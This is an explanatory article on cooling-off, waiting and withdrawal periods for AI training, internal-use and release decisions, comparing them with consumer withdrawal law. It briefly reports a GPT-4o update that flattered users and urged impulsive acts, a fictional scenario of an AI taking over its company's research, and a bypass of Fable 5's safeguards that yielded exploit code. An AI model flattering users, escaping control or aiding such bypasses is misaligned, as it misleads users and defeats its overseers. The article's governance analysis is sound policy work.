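# Cooling-off and withdrawal periods for irreversible AI development and deployment decisions

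## What a cooling-off period is

On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model (one that advances on the most capable models so far) before using it in research on its successors. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, chief executive Dario Amodei described the wait as a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own capabilities and uses the gains to improve itself again.

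A cooling-off period is a set time after a decision during which somebody can withdraw it with little loss, before it binds or takes irreversible effect. It is narrower than a waiting period, such as Anthropic's 14 days, which is a required delay before an act. Most people have used a cooling-off period as shoppers, when they returned goods within some days for a refund. In *Why Withdrawal Rights?*, Eidenmüller notes that almost every legal system accepts that promises must be kept, that a right to withdraw weakens this principle significantly, and that the popular case for such rights does not rest on a thorough analysis of their purposes. Anyone who wants a withdrawal right for AI also needs to justify it, because staff, customers and investors plan around a laboratory's decisions, and a decision that someone may yet cancel is less useful to them.

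Five questions define any particular version:

- Who may withdraw? It may be the person who took the decision, the other side of a bargain, or a third party such as a board committee. A rule that names nobody is only a delay.
- Until when? The period needs a start that everyone can date and a fixed end. "Until we are satisfied" does not qualify.
- On what grounds? A shopper usually needs none. If the holder must show a reason, the right becomes harder to abuse and also harder to use, particularly where the worry is real but the evidence is thin.
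- At what price? Ben-Shahar and Posner (2011), in *The Right to Withdraw in Contract Law*, model the right as a trade-off between letting buyers learn about what they have bought and protecting sellers from the loss of value in the meantime. For an AI laboratory the loss would consist mostly of time: idle computers, postponed revenue, ground that a rival gains.
- What happens if nobody acts? Normally the decision stands. A rule could also work the other way round, so that the decision lapses unless someone confirms it. A distracted or timid holder who does nothing lets the act go ahead under the normal rule and blocks it under the reverse one.

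Reuters and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) report answers to two of these questions for Anthropic's rule. The delay lasts 14 days, though Amodei said it could grow over time, and the research use may begin on the fifteenth day if nobody acts. Neither account names anyone who could cancel that use during the delay, so the questions of grounds and price do not apply.

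### The timeline of a decision

A decision that ends in something irreversible normally passes through four stages:

deliberation → decision → binding date → point of no return

During deliberation, people can change their minds without penalty. The decision is made when someone with the authority to choose does so. From the binding date onwards, anyone who backs out breaks a duty or loses something of value. After the point of no return, withdrawing can no longer restore the earlier situation.

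The cooling-off period runs from the decision to the date it becomes binding. It is useful only if the point of no return comes after that date, which is not guaranteed. Suppose a developer gives its board seven days to cancel a release, but its engineers make the model available for public download on the first day. The board still has the right to cancel, but the release can no longer be undone. A right to withdraw from such a decision therefore needs a standstill duty, which forbids carrying out the decision, or doing anything that would make it hard to undo, during the period. A shopper's right to withdraw can work without this duty because most goods can be returned.

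Several other arrangements sit on or near the same line, and people often use their names loosely.

| Arrangement | Where it falls | What ends it | Who can stop the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off period | From the decision to the binding date | A fixed date | The holder of the withdrawal right |
| Waiting period | Before an act, on either side of the decision | A fixed date | Possibly nobody |
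| Review window | Between notice of a planned act and the act | A fixed date, or an earlier answer | An outside body, if it has the power to object |
| Notice period | Between announcing an exit from an agreement and release from it | A fixed date | The party that is leaving, if it may take its notice back |
| Pause | In the middle of an activity | Usually a condition | Whoever can order the pause |
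| Veto | Anywhere before the act | It has no length of its own | The holder of the veto |

The categories partly overlap. A review window is a waiting period during which someone examines the decision. A notice period is also a cooling-off period for the decision to leave, as long as the party leaving can still reverse it.

The most common term in AI policy is "pause", which means something different from a cooling-off period. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work, other developers stop too, and all of them resume once safety thresholds are met. The scheme has four versions, ranging from a voluntary pause under public pressure to a legal duty. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers' own safety policies similarly set conditions for halting development and deployment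 if the developer's safeguards cannot manage the risk. These conditions can be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one developer for promising to pause "when necessary" without specifying what would make a pause necessary.

Unlike a pause, which starts in response to bad news, a cooling-off period applies to every decision of a given type, even if nobody has noticed a problem. This is its main advantage for AI, where tests may miss problems. Its main drawback is that it also delays harmless decisions.

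A veto is a power to refuse, with or without a deadline. If a company lets its safety committee cancel any launch within 14 days of approval, the committee has a veto during a cooling-off period. Finding someone suitable to hold the veto may be the harder part. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes control over frontier AI as a chain that crosses borders and runs from the model to the computing power, the application and the deployment, with no organisation in charge of all of it. Someone who can refuse at one link may have no say at the next.

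### A buyer, a merger and a release date

A buyer's right to return a pair of shoes is a simple example of a cooling-off period. Only the buyer has this right, and they don't need to give a reason, though they may have to pay the postage. If they do nothing, they keep the shoes.

Two firms that have agreed to merge are in a review window while they wait for clearance. A competition authority has a limited time to examine the merger, and the firms must not combine in the meantime. The authority can object only on the grounds that the merger would harm competition. The window itself gives neither firm a right to withdraw, which depends on their contract. If the authority does not act in time, the firms may usually complete the deal.

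The interval between a laboratory's announcement of a release date and the release itself fits none of the definitions well. It resembles a cooling-off period because the laboratory has decided to release but has made no binding commitment to the public, so it can cancel at any time before the date. But the date can be brought forward as easily as postponed, nobody has the specific power to cancel against the chief executive's wishes, and no standstill duty applies. Withdrawing also becomes harder as the date approaches, because customers make plans and competitors respond. An announced date therefore gives the laboratory an opportunity to reconsider but does not ensure that anyone will use it.

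A government can turn part of that interval into a review window. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* describes an American version, under a June 2026 order, for models that reach a certain level of cyber capability on a classified benchmark. The arrangement is voluntary, so it is closer to a request for time than to a veto.

### What AI developers decide

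How much the laboratory could take back depends on what it has decided to do, and for that a few terms are necessary.

A training run is the long computation that produces a model. A program starts with more or less random numbers and adjusts them repeatedly, using very large amounts of data, until the model performs well. The final numbers are the model weights. Scripps News describes them as the parameters that help determine how a model processes information, and reports that Anthropic is building new computing systems to protect its weights from theft. The precaution makes sense because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. A theft would be an irreversible release that nobody at the company had decided on, and no withdrawal right would apply to it.

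A working AI product includes more than the model's weights. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how to govern companies' internal use of AI, distinguishes the model from the AI system, which also includes a broader set of parameters around the model. A developer can change what surrounds the model, for instance by adding a filter, without changing the weights.

Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model, including its use to build later models. Anthropic's 14-day rule covers only use in building later models. Internal deployment gets less public attention than a launch, but it may be the point of no return. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues this using *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which an AI system takes over all of a company's AI research in late 2027 and builds a successor with aims of its own. Company and government leaders defer to the successor by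 December of that year, but the disaster does not come until 2030. A cooling-off period that began with the public release of such a system would begin too late. The scenario does not show that events will happen in this order, but the question of which decision a withdrawal period should apply to does not depend on its details.

Public release takes two main forms, which the policy writer Dean W. Ball separates in a draft statute. Hosted inference means serving a model through a website, an app or a programming interface, and open-weights release means making its parameters available for download. In a hosted release, the model stays on machines that the developer controls or contracts for, and the developer can switch it off. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, provides for returning to an earlier version or discontinuing a model if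 serious misuse emerges, with removal from the market as a last resort.

A developer that releases a model's weights openly cannot recall the copies. Under Ball's draft, a person who substantially modifies an existing model's weights becomes the developer of the modified model, so a single release can lead to many developers, none of whom took part in the original decision. *Who Can Say No?* similarly argues that once the weights are public, there is no company in which to place a supervisor.

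### Withdrawing from an act and withdrawing from a promise

The decisions discussed so far have been decisions to do something, such as train, deploy or release a model. People also withdraw from promises not to do something. Fewer risky releases will go ahead if a laboratory can easily cancel a release, but more will if it can easily cancel a promise to delay them.

Both kinds occur in AI. *Silent Revision* (2026), which tracks changes in developers' safety frameworks, reproduces an early commitment by Anthropic to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Under a later wording, the company commits to delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A company that loosens such a policy is also using a withdrawal right, which it alone holds and can exercise without notice.

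Proposals for international agreements have to address withdrawal, since states rarely give up the option to leave. Two proposals disagree about whether the greater danger is a state outside the agreement getting ahead or a member leaving. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) includes a withdrawal clause largely on the assumption that an outside state has a realistic chance of developing frontier AI while members are still bound by the agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also lets states leave but makes it difficult, because one departure could set off others. Its draft has a 12-month period in which the departing state must help certify that it will be unable to build dangerous systems afterwards.

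As a general rule, then, it should be quick and easy to back out of a decision to act, and slow to back out of a promise to hold back. The exception is that parties might refuse to sign a promise they could never leave, and a promise with an exit may restrain them more than no promise. One rule can also do both. If a laboratory had to wait a month between announcing a weaker safety policy and acting on it, and its board could reverse the change during that month, the month would be a cooling-off period for the decision to abandon restraint.

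### Whether anyone has proposed one for AI

As of the end of November 2026, no published proposal appears to use the term "cooling-off right" for a right over decisions to train, use or release AI, though there may be an obscure one that does.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) recommends "cooling-off periods" as one protection against established AI companies capturing the body meant to oversee them. The term there probably has its usual public-service meaning, a period during which officials may not move to the firms they supervised. That meaning is unrelated to withdrawing a release.

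Rights to challenge decisions made by AI systems also differ from cooling-off periods. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that, from January 2027, Colorado will let consumers ask for human review of an adverse outcome "to the extent commercially reasonable". Someone who has been refused a loan wants the refusal reviewed and has no particular interest in whether the lender should have adopted the model.

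*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists speed limits as one of five principles for legislation on frontier AI, along with risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and pacing. A law based on these principles could require waiting periods. Legislators would have to decide separately whether anyone could cancel a decision during the wait.

The closest proposal to a cooling-off period may be in *Real Option AI* (2025), an economic paper that recommends certificates of reversibility and short "quiet windows", announced in advance and limited in length. The windows regulate when developers disclose information, and the paper warns against letting the whole industry go quiet at once. The certificates are more relevant to cooling-off periods because the holder of a withdrawal right would need them to know how much time and disruption withdrawal would involve. They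 would record how long it takes to return to an earlier state, whether the systems that depend on a model can be isolated from it, and whether an auditor can check.

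## Withdrawal rights in consumer law

For decades, consumer law has let buyers cancel some purchases within a fixed time. American states took the idea from Britain's Hire Purchase Act of 1964. Sovern reports in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014) that they have since passed hundreds of statutes requiring sellers to give buyers written notice of a right to cancel purchases such as dance lessons and gym memberships.

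### Three days after a sale at home

The Federal Trade Commission's *Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* lets a buyer cancel until midnight of the third business day after the sale. Business days include Saturdays but not Sundays or federal holidays. The rule covers sales in which the seller approaches the buyer in person and the buyer agrees away from the seller's premises, such as in a home, workplace, hotel room or fairground. The price must be at least $25 for sales at the buyer's home or $130 for sales elsewhere. The rule excludes sales made entirely by post or telephone and sales of land, insurance and securities.

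The buyer can cancel without giving a reason or paying a penalty. The seller must refund the money and return any trade-in within ten business days. The buyer must make the goods available at home in substantially the same condition as when they arrived, and may keep them if the seller doesn't collect them within 20 days.

A buyer can waive the right only if they contacted the seller first, need the goods or services for an immediate personal emergency, and handwrite a signed and dated statement that describes the situation and waives the right. A seller who prints a waiver in the contract breaks the rule. These restrictions make it difficult for sellers to collect waivers as a routine part of a sale.

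The rule also places a small standstill duty on the seller. The seller may deliver the goods at once but may not transfer the buyer's debt to a finance company until midnight of the fifth business day, presumably because a lender that had bought the debt would expect payment even if the buyer cancelled.

### Fourteen days for a purchase at a distance

The European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), usually called the Consumer Rights Directive, gives consumers 14 days to withdraw, without giving a reason, from contracts they make at a distance or away from business premises. The period starts when the consumer receives the goods or, for services, when the parties make the contract. If the trader does not tell the consumer about the right, the period is extended by up to 12 months. If the trader supplies the information during those months,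 the consumer has 14 days from then to withdraw.

The directive divides the costs of withdrawal between the trader and the buyer. The trader refunds the price and the standard delivery charge. The buyer pays to return the goods, unless the trader has agreed to pay or failed to tell the buyer about this cost. The buyer also pays for any loss of value caused by handling the goods more than necessary to find out what they are like and whether they work. For example, a buyer can try on a jacket for free but may have to pay for any value it loses if they wear it to a party. Eidenmüller mentions retailers' reports of customers who "borrow" wedding dresses and evening wear for a single event, and he thinks it sensible to charge for such use.

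The most recent change makes it easier to withdraw. Since 19 June 2026, traders who sell through websites or apps have had to provide a prominent "withdrawal button" (De Smedt, *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts*). The buyer first declares the withdrawal and then confirms it (Heywood, *EU withdrawal buttons required for consumer online contracts from June 19 2026*). Buyers can still use a form or an email (ECC Finland, *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function*). Shortly before the deadline, Belgium had yet to write the requirement into its own law (Lexgo, *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops*).

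### Where the right ends

A buyer loses the right to withdraw from a service contract once the trader has fully performed it, provided the buyer asked for the work to begin early and acknowledged that the right would end on completion. A buyer who withdraws partway through pays for the work already done. For digital content without a physical medium, such as a downloaded film, the European Union's directive ends the right as soon as performance begins, provided the buyer consented beforehand and acknowledged losing the right.

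Most of the other exceptions follow the same reasoning. Consumers cannot withdraw from a purchase of made-to-order goods, food that will soon spoil, or goods with a broken hygiene seal, because the seller could not resell the returned goods. A few exceptions have other purposes, such as preventing buyers from speculating at the seller's expense when the price follows a financial market. The American rule makes no exception for perishable goods. When the Federal Trade Commission invited comments on the rule in 2009, the only merchant to object was a seller of fresh fish, who complained that customers who cancelled could in effect eat the fish for free.

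Consumer law can end the right to withdraw where performance becomes irreversible because the buyer has agreed to this and bears the consequences. Most people affected by an open-weight release have not agreed to it, so a right to cancel the release cannot simply end when the download begins and needs a standstill duty instead.

American mortgage law already imposes such a duty. Under Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, borrowers who pledge their existing home as security for certain loans have three business days to cancel. The lender may not pay out the money during that time, except into escrow.

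A standstill also makes it harder to learn during the period. Sovern notes that American sellers often withhold goods until the three days are over, so buyers cannot judge their quality in time. In a 1981 survey for the Federal Trade Commission, 81.8 per cent of buyers said their purchase had arrived only after the period ended. European buyers, by contrast, already have the goods when the period starts. A developer that cannot release a model during the period will learn nothing from its users, so new information has to come from tests or people who already have access.

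### Reasons to let a buyer out

Eidenmüller would grant a withdrawal right only where its benefits clearly exceed its costs. The right lets buyers escape contracts that cost more than they are worth to them, but it also creates costs through the work of reversing sales, uncertainty during the withdrawal period, and delay. In a competitive market, all buyers pay these costs through higher prices, including those who never cancel. He cites a study by Borges and Irlenbusch in which 10 per cent of customers accounted for 40 per cent of withdrawals. He then examines whether missing information, outside pressure, or the buyer's own errors of judgement could justify the right.

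The usual problem with buying at a distance is that buyers lack information, such as whether a coat will fit. If buyers cannot recognise good quality, they will pay only for average quality, which drives out the better sellers and lowers the average further. A right to return the product reduces this problem. Offering that right also signals good quality, because it costs little for a seller whose customers rarely return anything. Inderst and Ottaviani (2009) add in *Sales Talk, Cancellation Terms, and the Role of Consumer Protection* that a seller's advice becomes more credible when the buyer can cancel on good terms, though their model also predicts too many purchases and returns.

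If good sellers gain from offering the right, the law may not need to force them to. Eidenmüller concludes that the law should instead require sellers to offer a choice between a contract with the right and a slightly cheaper one without it. Ben-Shahar and Posner prefer a default, under which the buyer has the right unless the contract excludes it. Eidenmüller replies that many businesses would exclude it in their standard terms. He also finds their model too narrow because it covers only buyers who are unsure how much they value a product.

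A withdrawal right is of little use if the holder learns nothing during the withdrawal period. Eidenmüller gives the example of medical and legal services, whose quality a lay person cannot judge before or after paying for them. The period ends before the client has any basis for a decision. A laboratory that waited 14 days without testing anything would be in much the same position.

The American rule was mainly meant to protect buyers from outside pressure. One witness at the Federal Trade Commission's hearings in 1971 described a salesman who offered people $5 to let him in and then sold them a vacuum cleaner. Others described buyers who signed because they were too polite to ask a visitor to leave. Eidenmüller accepts a compulsory withdrawal right for such sales, because the same pressure would affect a buyer's choice about whether to have the right. But he opposes extending it to every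 contract made away from a shop. He argues that sales staff in shops can be just as insistent, and that a right covering all contracts would leave buyers with no reason to think before they sign.

Others doubted the problem was large enough to need a rule. Fred McChesney argued in 1984 that the Federal Trade Commission had addressed "nonexistent problems" at real cost to consumers. Another survey that the Commission sponsored in 1981 gives some support to his view. Of the 53 executives who knew their company's practices before the rule took effect, 81 per cent said the company had already let customers cancel. Sovern, who reviewed the same record, thinks both supporters and critics of the rule could have found evidence for their views in it.

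Buyers also make mistakes on their own, for instance because they are too optimistic. Eidenmüller considers a withdrawal right justified where such errors are serious and normally disappear within the period. Many errors don't disappear that quickly, because a loan agreement that was too complicated to understand at signing will be just as complicated a few days later. He still supports the right for loans, timeshares and life insurance, because the sums are large, sales staff often apply pressure, and the period gives the buyer time to ask someone else.

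*Regulation for Conservatives* (Camerer, Issacharoff, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2003) makes a general case for rules that greatly help people who make mistakes and do little harm to people who do not. It calls such rules "asymmetrically paternalistic" and includes cooling-off periods among its examples, since they give an excited buyer time to calm down and delay a calm buyer by only a few days.

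Even a few days' delay can matter to people who have already made up their minds. In 1974 Congress passed the Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act (RESPA), which required lenders to give home buyers certain information at least twelve days before completion. Sovern recounts that buyers impatient to move in mobbed Senator William Proxmire at a Green Bay Packers football game and chanted "down with RESPA". Congress later amended the law, and the minimum had fallen to one business day by the time Sovern wrote.

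### How often buyers cancel

Sovern's survey is the most detailed evidence on how buyers use the American right. In 2010 his research assistants telephoned 1,875 businesses that they thought had to offer a cooling-off period. Only 200 answered the questions, 175 of them home improvement contractors and 25 of them gyms. Of these, 155 said they gave buyers the required notice. Among those 155, 35 per cent said buyers never cancelled within three days, another 29 per cent said fewer than 1 per cent did, and only 3 per cent said a tenth or more did.

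These answers are limited evidence because nine in ten businesses did not take part, and the sellers with the worst methods were probably the least willing to talk. Those that did take part relied on memory. But earlier American studies also found few cancellations, as did European studies of doorstep sales.

| Evidence | Right | How many cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut dealers, 1969 | One day | Seven of about 44 dealers said that customers had used it |
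| Survey of more than 1,400 consumers, 1981 | Three business days | None |
| Survey of company executives, 1981 | Three business days | 0.3% of contracts, by their own estimates |
| Sovern's survey, 2010 | Three business days | 2% of buyers or fewer, at nearly three quarters of businesses |
| Doorstep studies that Eidenmüller cites | Various | 2–5% |
| Distance-selling studies that Eidenmüller cites | Various | 15–35% |

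The much higher rate in distance selling is probably due to what buyers learn during the period. Someone who orders shoes online can try them on, while someone who has hired a builder usually has nothing to inspect until the period ends. Sovern says in *Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2014) that many consumers do not realise they want to cancel until it is too late.

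A low cancellation rate could also mean that the rule works. In Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern concedes that sellers may offer better deals because buyers can back out. He was more sceptical in his 2014 article, because a dishonest seller has little to fear from cancellations if they are rare. The 1981 consumer survey suggests more simply that few buyers had reason to cancel, since only 28 of those surveyed were less than very satisfied with their purchase.

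Psychology may explain some of the rest. Sovern describes an experiment in which researchers gave some people coffee mugs and others chocolate bars. About nine in ten refused to swap, although they had not chosen the item and had owned it only briefly. People also become more confident in a choice once they have made it. In another study, participants rated a racehorse more highly after predicting that it would win. A buyer who has just signed a contract is therefore likely to overlook reasons to cancel it.

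A right to cancel may even make people less careful. Sovern cites research finding that buyers overestimate how likely they are to cancel. They agree to things they are unsure about because they expect to reconsider, but then do not. A board might likewise approve a doubtful release more readily if it knew it could cancel within two weeks.

Buyers seem to cancel more often when sellers tell them about the right aloud as well as in writing. In Sovern's survey, 53 per cent of sellers who gave only a written notice said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27 per cent of those who also mentioned the right aloud. The sellers chose whether to mention it, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap.

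A more drastic remedy is to let the contract lapse unless the buyer confirms it. Harrison reports in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* that customers with a cooling-off period did not change their minds even when they considered the alternative better, and that around 30 per cent responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to opt in. Eidenmüller rejected such a rule, mainly because buyers would have to confirm many contracts they did not regret. This objection is weaker for a laboratory that releases only a few major models a year.

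In Sovern's survey, 83 per cent of the sellers who answered the question said the right to cancel had cost them nothing or very little. He worries more about legislators adopting a cooling-off period instead of something more effective. First Alliance, a lender he calls predatory, defended its treatment of a borrower in the press by pointing out that the borrower had two chances to cancel. An AI company could defend a reckless release in the same way if its board had a right to cancel and never used it.

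### When everyone has to wait

The evidence is stronger for delays that do not depend on anyone deciding to cancel. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) uses changes in US state law since 1970 to compare gun deaths with and without laws that make buyers wait, usually for a few days, before they receive a handgun. It estimates that waiting periods reduce gun homicides by about 17 per cent. It also estimates that they reduce gun suicides by 7 to 11 per cent, but this result is less certain because it varies more with the statistical method.

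States that adopt waiting periods may differ from other states in ways that also affect violence. Luca and colleagues therefore examined the Brady Act, a federal law that in 1994 imposed a temporary waiting period on states without one. Homicides fell in those states too. But the law also required background checks, so the two effects are difficult to separate completely.

The study measured deaths and does not show how many buyers changed their minds. Some may have calmed down, and others may never have come back for the gun. In either case, the buyer did not need to admit a mistake or fill in a form, because the law made them wait a few days to get the gun. For AI, this is better evidence for a standstill duty than for a right to cancel. The comparison is loose, though, because a company's reasons for releasing a model may last longer than anger, which often fades within days.

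### From a buyer to a board

Eidenmüller would not extend withdrawal rights to businesses, except as an optional right in distance selling. He argues that businesses are better informed than consumers and more used to deadlines and aggressive sales methods. Since 2008, however, Germany has given businesses 14 days to withdraw from insurance contracts that last more than a month, and cooling-off periods also exist for franchise buyers. *Cooling off periods in franchise contracts* (2017) argues that the franchise periods did not solve the problems they were meant to solve, and that they have survived because government advisers found new justifications for them.

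The case against a withdrawal right for businesses applies even more clearly to the board of an AI company. The board has lawyers, technical staff and briefing papers. It normally knows that a decision is coming, and it can postpone the vote if it wants more time. Directors with these advantages seem unlikely to decide better two weeks later.

Boards also work under pressure. A competitor may have announced a launch, customers may be waiting, and the managers who write the briefing papers may want a quick approval. A cooling-off period after the vote would help if the pressure came from the meeting itself, for example because directors had received a long safety report the night before. It would help much less with competitive pressure, which will be just as strong afterwards. Under Eidenmüller's standard, a cooling-off period is justified only if the distortion normally passes before the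 period ends.

Another answer comes from research on escalating commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one has already invested in it. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked business students to play an executive allocating a company's research money. Some chose which of two divisions to support, while others learned that a previous executive had made the choice. All of them then found out how the division had performed and decided how much more to give it. Students gave the most to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

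This was a role-play with students, so it is weak evidence of how strong the effect would be in a real boardroom. Still, directors who have approved an expensive training run have a personal stake in its success, and they may treat a worrying test result as a problem to manage on the way to release. A compulsory waiting period would give them an occasion to look at the result again.

However, the same research suggests they would make little use of it. People who feel responsible for a decision tend to defend it, much as buyers become attached to what they have just bought. Escalating commitment therefore supports giving the withdrawal right to someone who took no part in the original decision more than it supports giving the board more time.

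Of the reasons for giving consumers withdrawal rights, missing information applies best to a board's decision to release an AI system. Directors depend on what managers tell them, some tests may finish only after the vote, and employees may not object until they hear that the release is going ahead. A withdrawal period would let the board reconsider once it had this information, just as a shopper can try on a coat before deciding whether to keep it.

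Boards and shoppers still differ in who bears the loss from a bad decision, which the theory of consumer contracts does not address. A shopper who keeps a bad purchase bears most of the loss, but a company that goes ahead with a dangerous release may profit from it while other people bear most of the harm. Even calm, well-informed directors with no deadline could make a choice that is good for the company and bad for everyone else. More time to reflect would not change that choice, because it was not a mistake from the company's point of view.

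## Which AI decisions can be undone, and until when

Few decisions about AI can be undone as fully as the purchase of a coat, which the shopper can return for a refund and the shop can sell again. A laboratory can switch off a model it has released, but people will already have read its answers and acted on them. The value of a withdrawal right therefore depends on what withdrawal would restore, how completely, how fast and at whose cost.

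### Degrees of irreversibility

Decisions fall roughly into four groups:

- **Reversible:** the earlier situation returns and nobody loses much.
- **Reversible at a cost:** the earlier situation returns, but somebody has lost money or time.
- **Stoppable:** withdrawal prevents further effects, but the effects so far remain.
- **Irreversible:** the effects continue whatever the decision-maker does.

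A decision can move down this list over time. A hosted release is reversible until the laboratory announces it, reversible at a cost once customers have prepared for it, and only stoppable once people are using the model.

How quickly a developer needs to act depends on the harm. Correcting a model that flatters its users within a day is fast, but a model that is helping someone break into a hospital's computers needs to be stopped sooner.

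Most public evidence about withdrawal comes from released models. For decisions made before release, the point of no return must be inferred from what each decision involves.

| Decision | Degree | Point of no return | What survives withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | Reversible at a cost | When someone steals the weights, or the model acts outside the developer's systems | Lessons that staff have learned; saved copies, unless the developer deletes them; rivals' responses if they heard of the run |
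| Using a model internally | Stoppable | When the model's work spreads through the company, or the model affects outside systems | Code and research the model produced; staff's reliance on it |
| Letting a model help train its successor | Stoppable, but harder to undo each week | When staff can no longer separate the model's contributions from everyone else's | Methods and ideas; any flaw the successor has picked up |
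| Giving partners access | Stoppable if hosted, irreversible if partners can keep copies | The first consequential use, or the first download | Outputs, published findings, products that partners have built |
| Hosted release | Stoppable | A separate one for each answer that somebody acts on | Outputs, known ways around the safeguards, users' dependence, rivals' responses |
| Open-weight release | Irreversible | The first download by someone who will not delete the copy | Every copy and every modified version |

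Training runs are expensive but fairly easy to withdraw from. Developers normally save copies of a model at intervals during training, so they can stop a run and resume it later from the last copy. They lose computing time and perhaps their competitive position, but little changes outside their organization.

The point after which a decision can no longer be undone is hardest to identify when a model helps train its successor. The older model may write some of the training data, fix the training code and help judge the results. A developer that later distrusts the older model would have to find all of these contributions and decide which to discard. It might have to restart the training, and even then its researchers would remember what they had learned from the older model.

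### A rollback in about a day

In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. This reduced the problem without changing the model's weights. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. They could move this fast because they still had the old version and controlled access to both versions.

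OpenAI quickly rolled back the GPT-4o update, but this did not undo the conversations of the previous few days. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) puts the number of active users at 500 million, and VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the model had supported outright delusions and destructive ideas. The rollback did not help anyone who had already acted on such a reply over the weekend.

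A cooling-off period before the launch might not have prevented the problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had already said the model felt "slightly off". The company had no launch test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Managers weighed the testers' doubts against these results and went ahead, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to investigate the doubts, or if someone who took them more seriously could have cancelled the launch.

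Two days of ordinary use revealed what the tests had missed. This supports putting the withdrawal period after a hosted release, when the developer can learn from users, much as European shoppers can examine goods at home before deciding whether to keep them. A withdrawal period after an open-weight release would come too late, but a developer can host a preview first, as the French company Mistral has done.

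OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it did not announce it in advance. A rule that applied only to major launches would probably not have covered it.

### A model withdrawn and restored

Access to Anthropic's hosted model Claude Fable 5 was suspended for everyone and later restored. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was open only to selected partners working on cyber defence.

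Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, Anthropic received a government order barring all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the order came from the Commerce Department, which used export controls meant to protect national security. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone.

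The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including competitors' models, could do the same. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes a more serious bypass that reached the cyber capabilities of Mythos. It also mentions a possible fear that a group linked to China would use the method, citing anonymous sources. The order gave no details of the security concern, so much of the public record comes from Anthropic, which opposed the order.

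On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a first group of users. The group consisted of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

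The costs fell on several groups:

- **Customers** lost the model for almost three weeks. Forrester's *Total Recall* considers a substantial effect on businesses unlikely, because most had not yet built anything important on a model that was three days old. It warns that a later suspension could be worse.
- **Programmers** got a more restrictive model back. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases. By Anthropic's own account, it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding.
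- **Anthropic** made promises to the government, including earlier access to future models and staff to help test them. Its prospectus for investors, as described in Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), warns that similar actions could cause "significant reputational harm". The report gives no sum for the lost business.

Forrester's point about timing supports an early withdrawal period. Each week, more customers build a model into their products and fewer keep a tested alternative, so withdrawing it disrupts them more. A developer can reduce this disruption by telling customers that a release is provisional and by keeping its older models running. When Anthropic cut off Fable 5, its other models remained available.

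The episode also suggests that developers need a way to withdraw a model from some people and not others. Forrester argues that Anthropic could have avoided a general suspension if it had been able to show that it was excluding only foreign nationals, though Forrester thinks such checks would be difficult in practice.

The government could cancel the release without bearing most of the consequences. An outside body in that position may be too quick to withdraw a model, just as a company's directors may be too slow. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted a clear legal process based on technical facts. It claimed that the standard applied to Fable 5 would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the order did not specify what it had to fix.

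### Copies that Meta could not recall

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to approved researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence. *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that a week later, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the whole package on BitTorrent, which lets people download files from one another's computers. Others soon put copies on the websites GitHub and Hugging Face.

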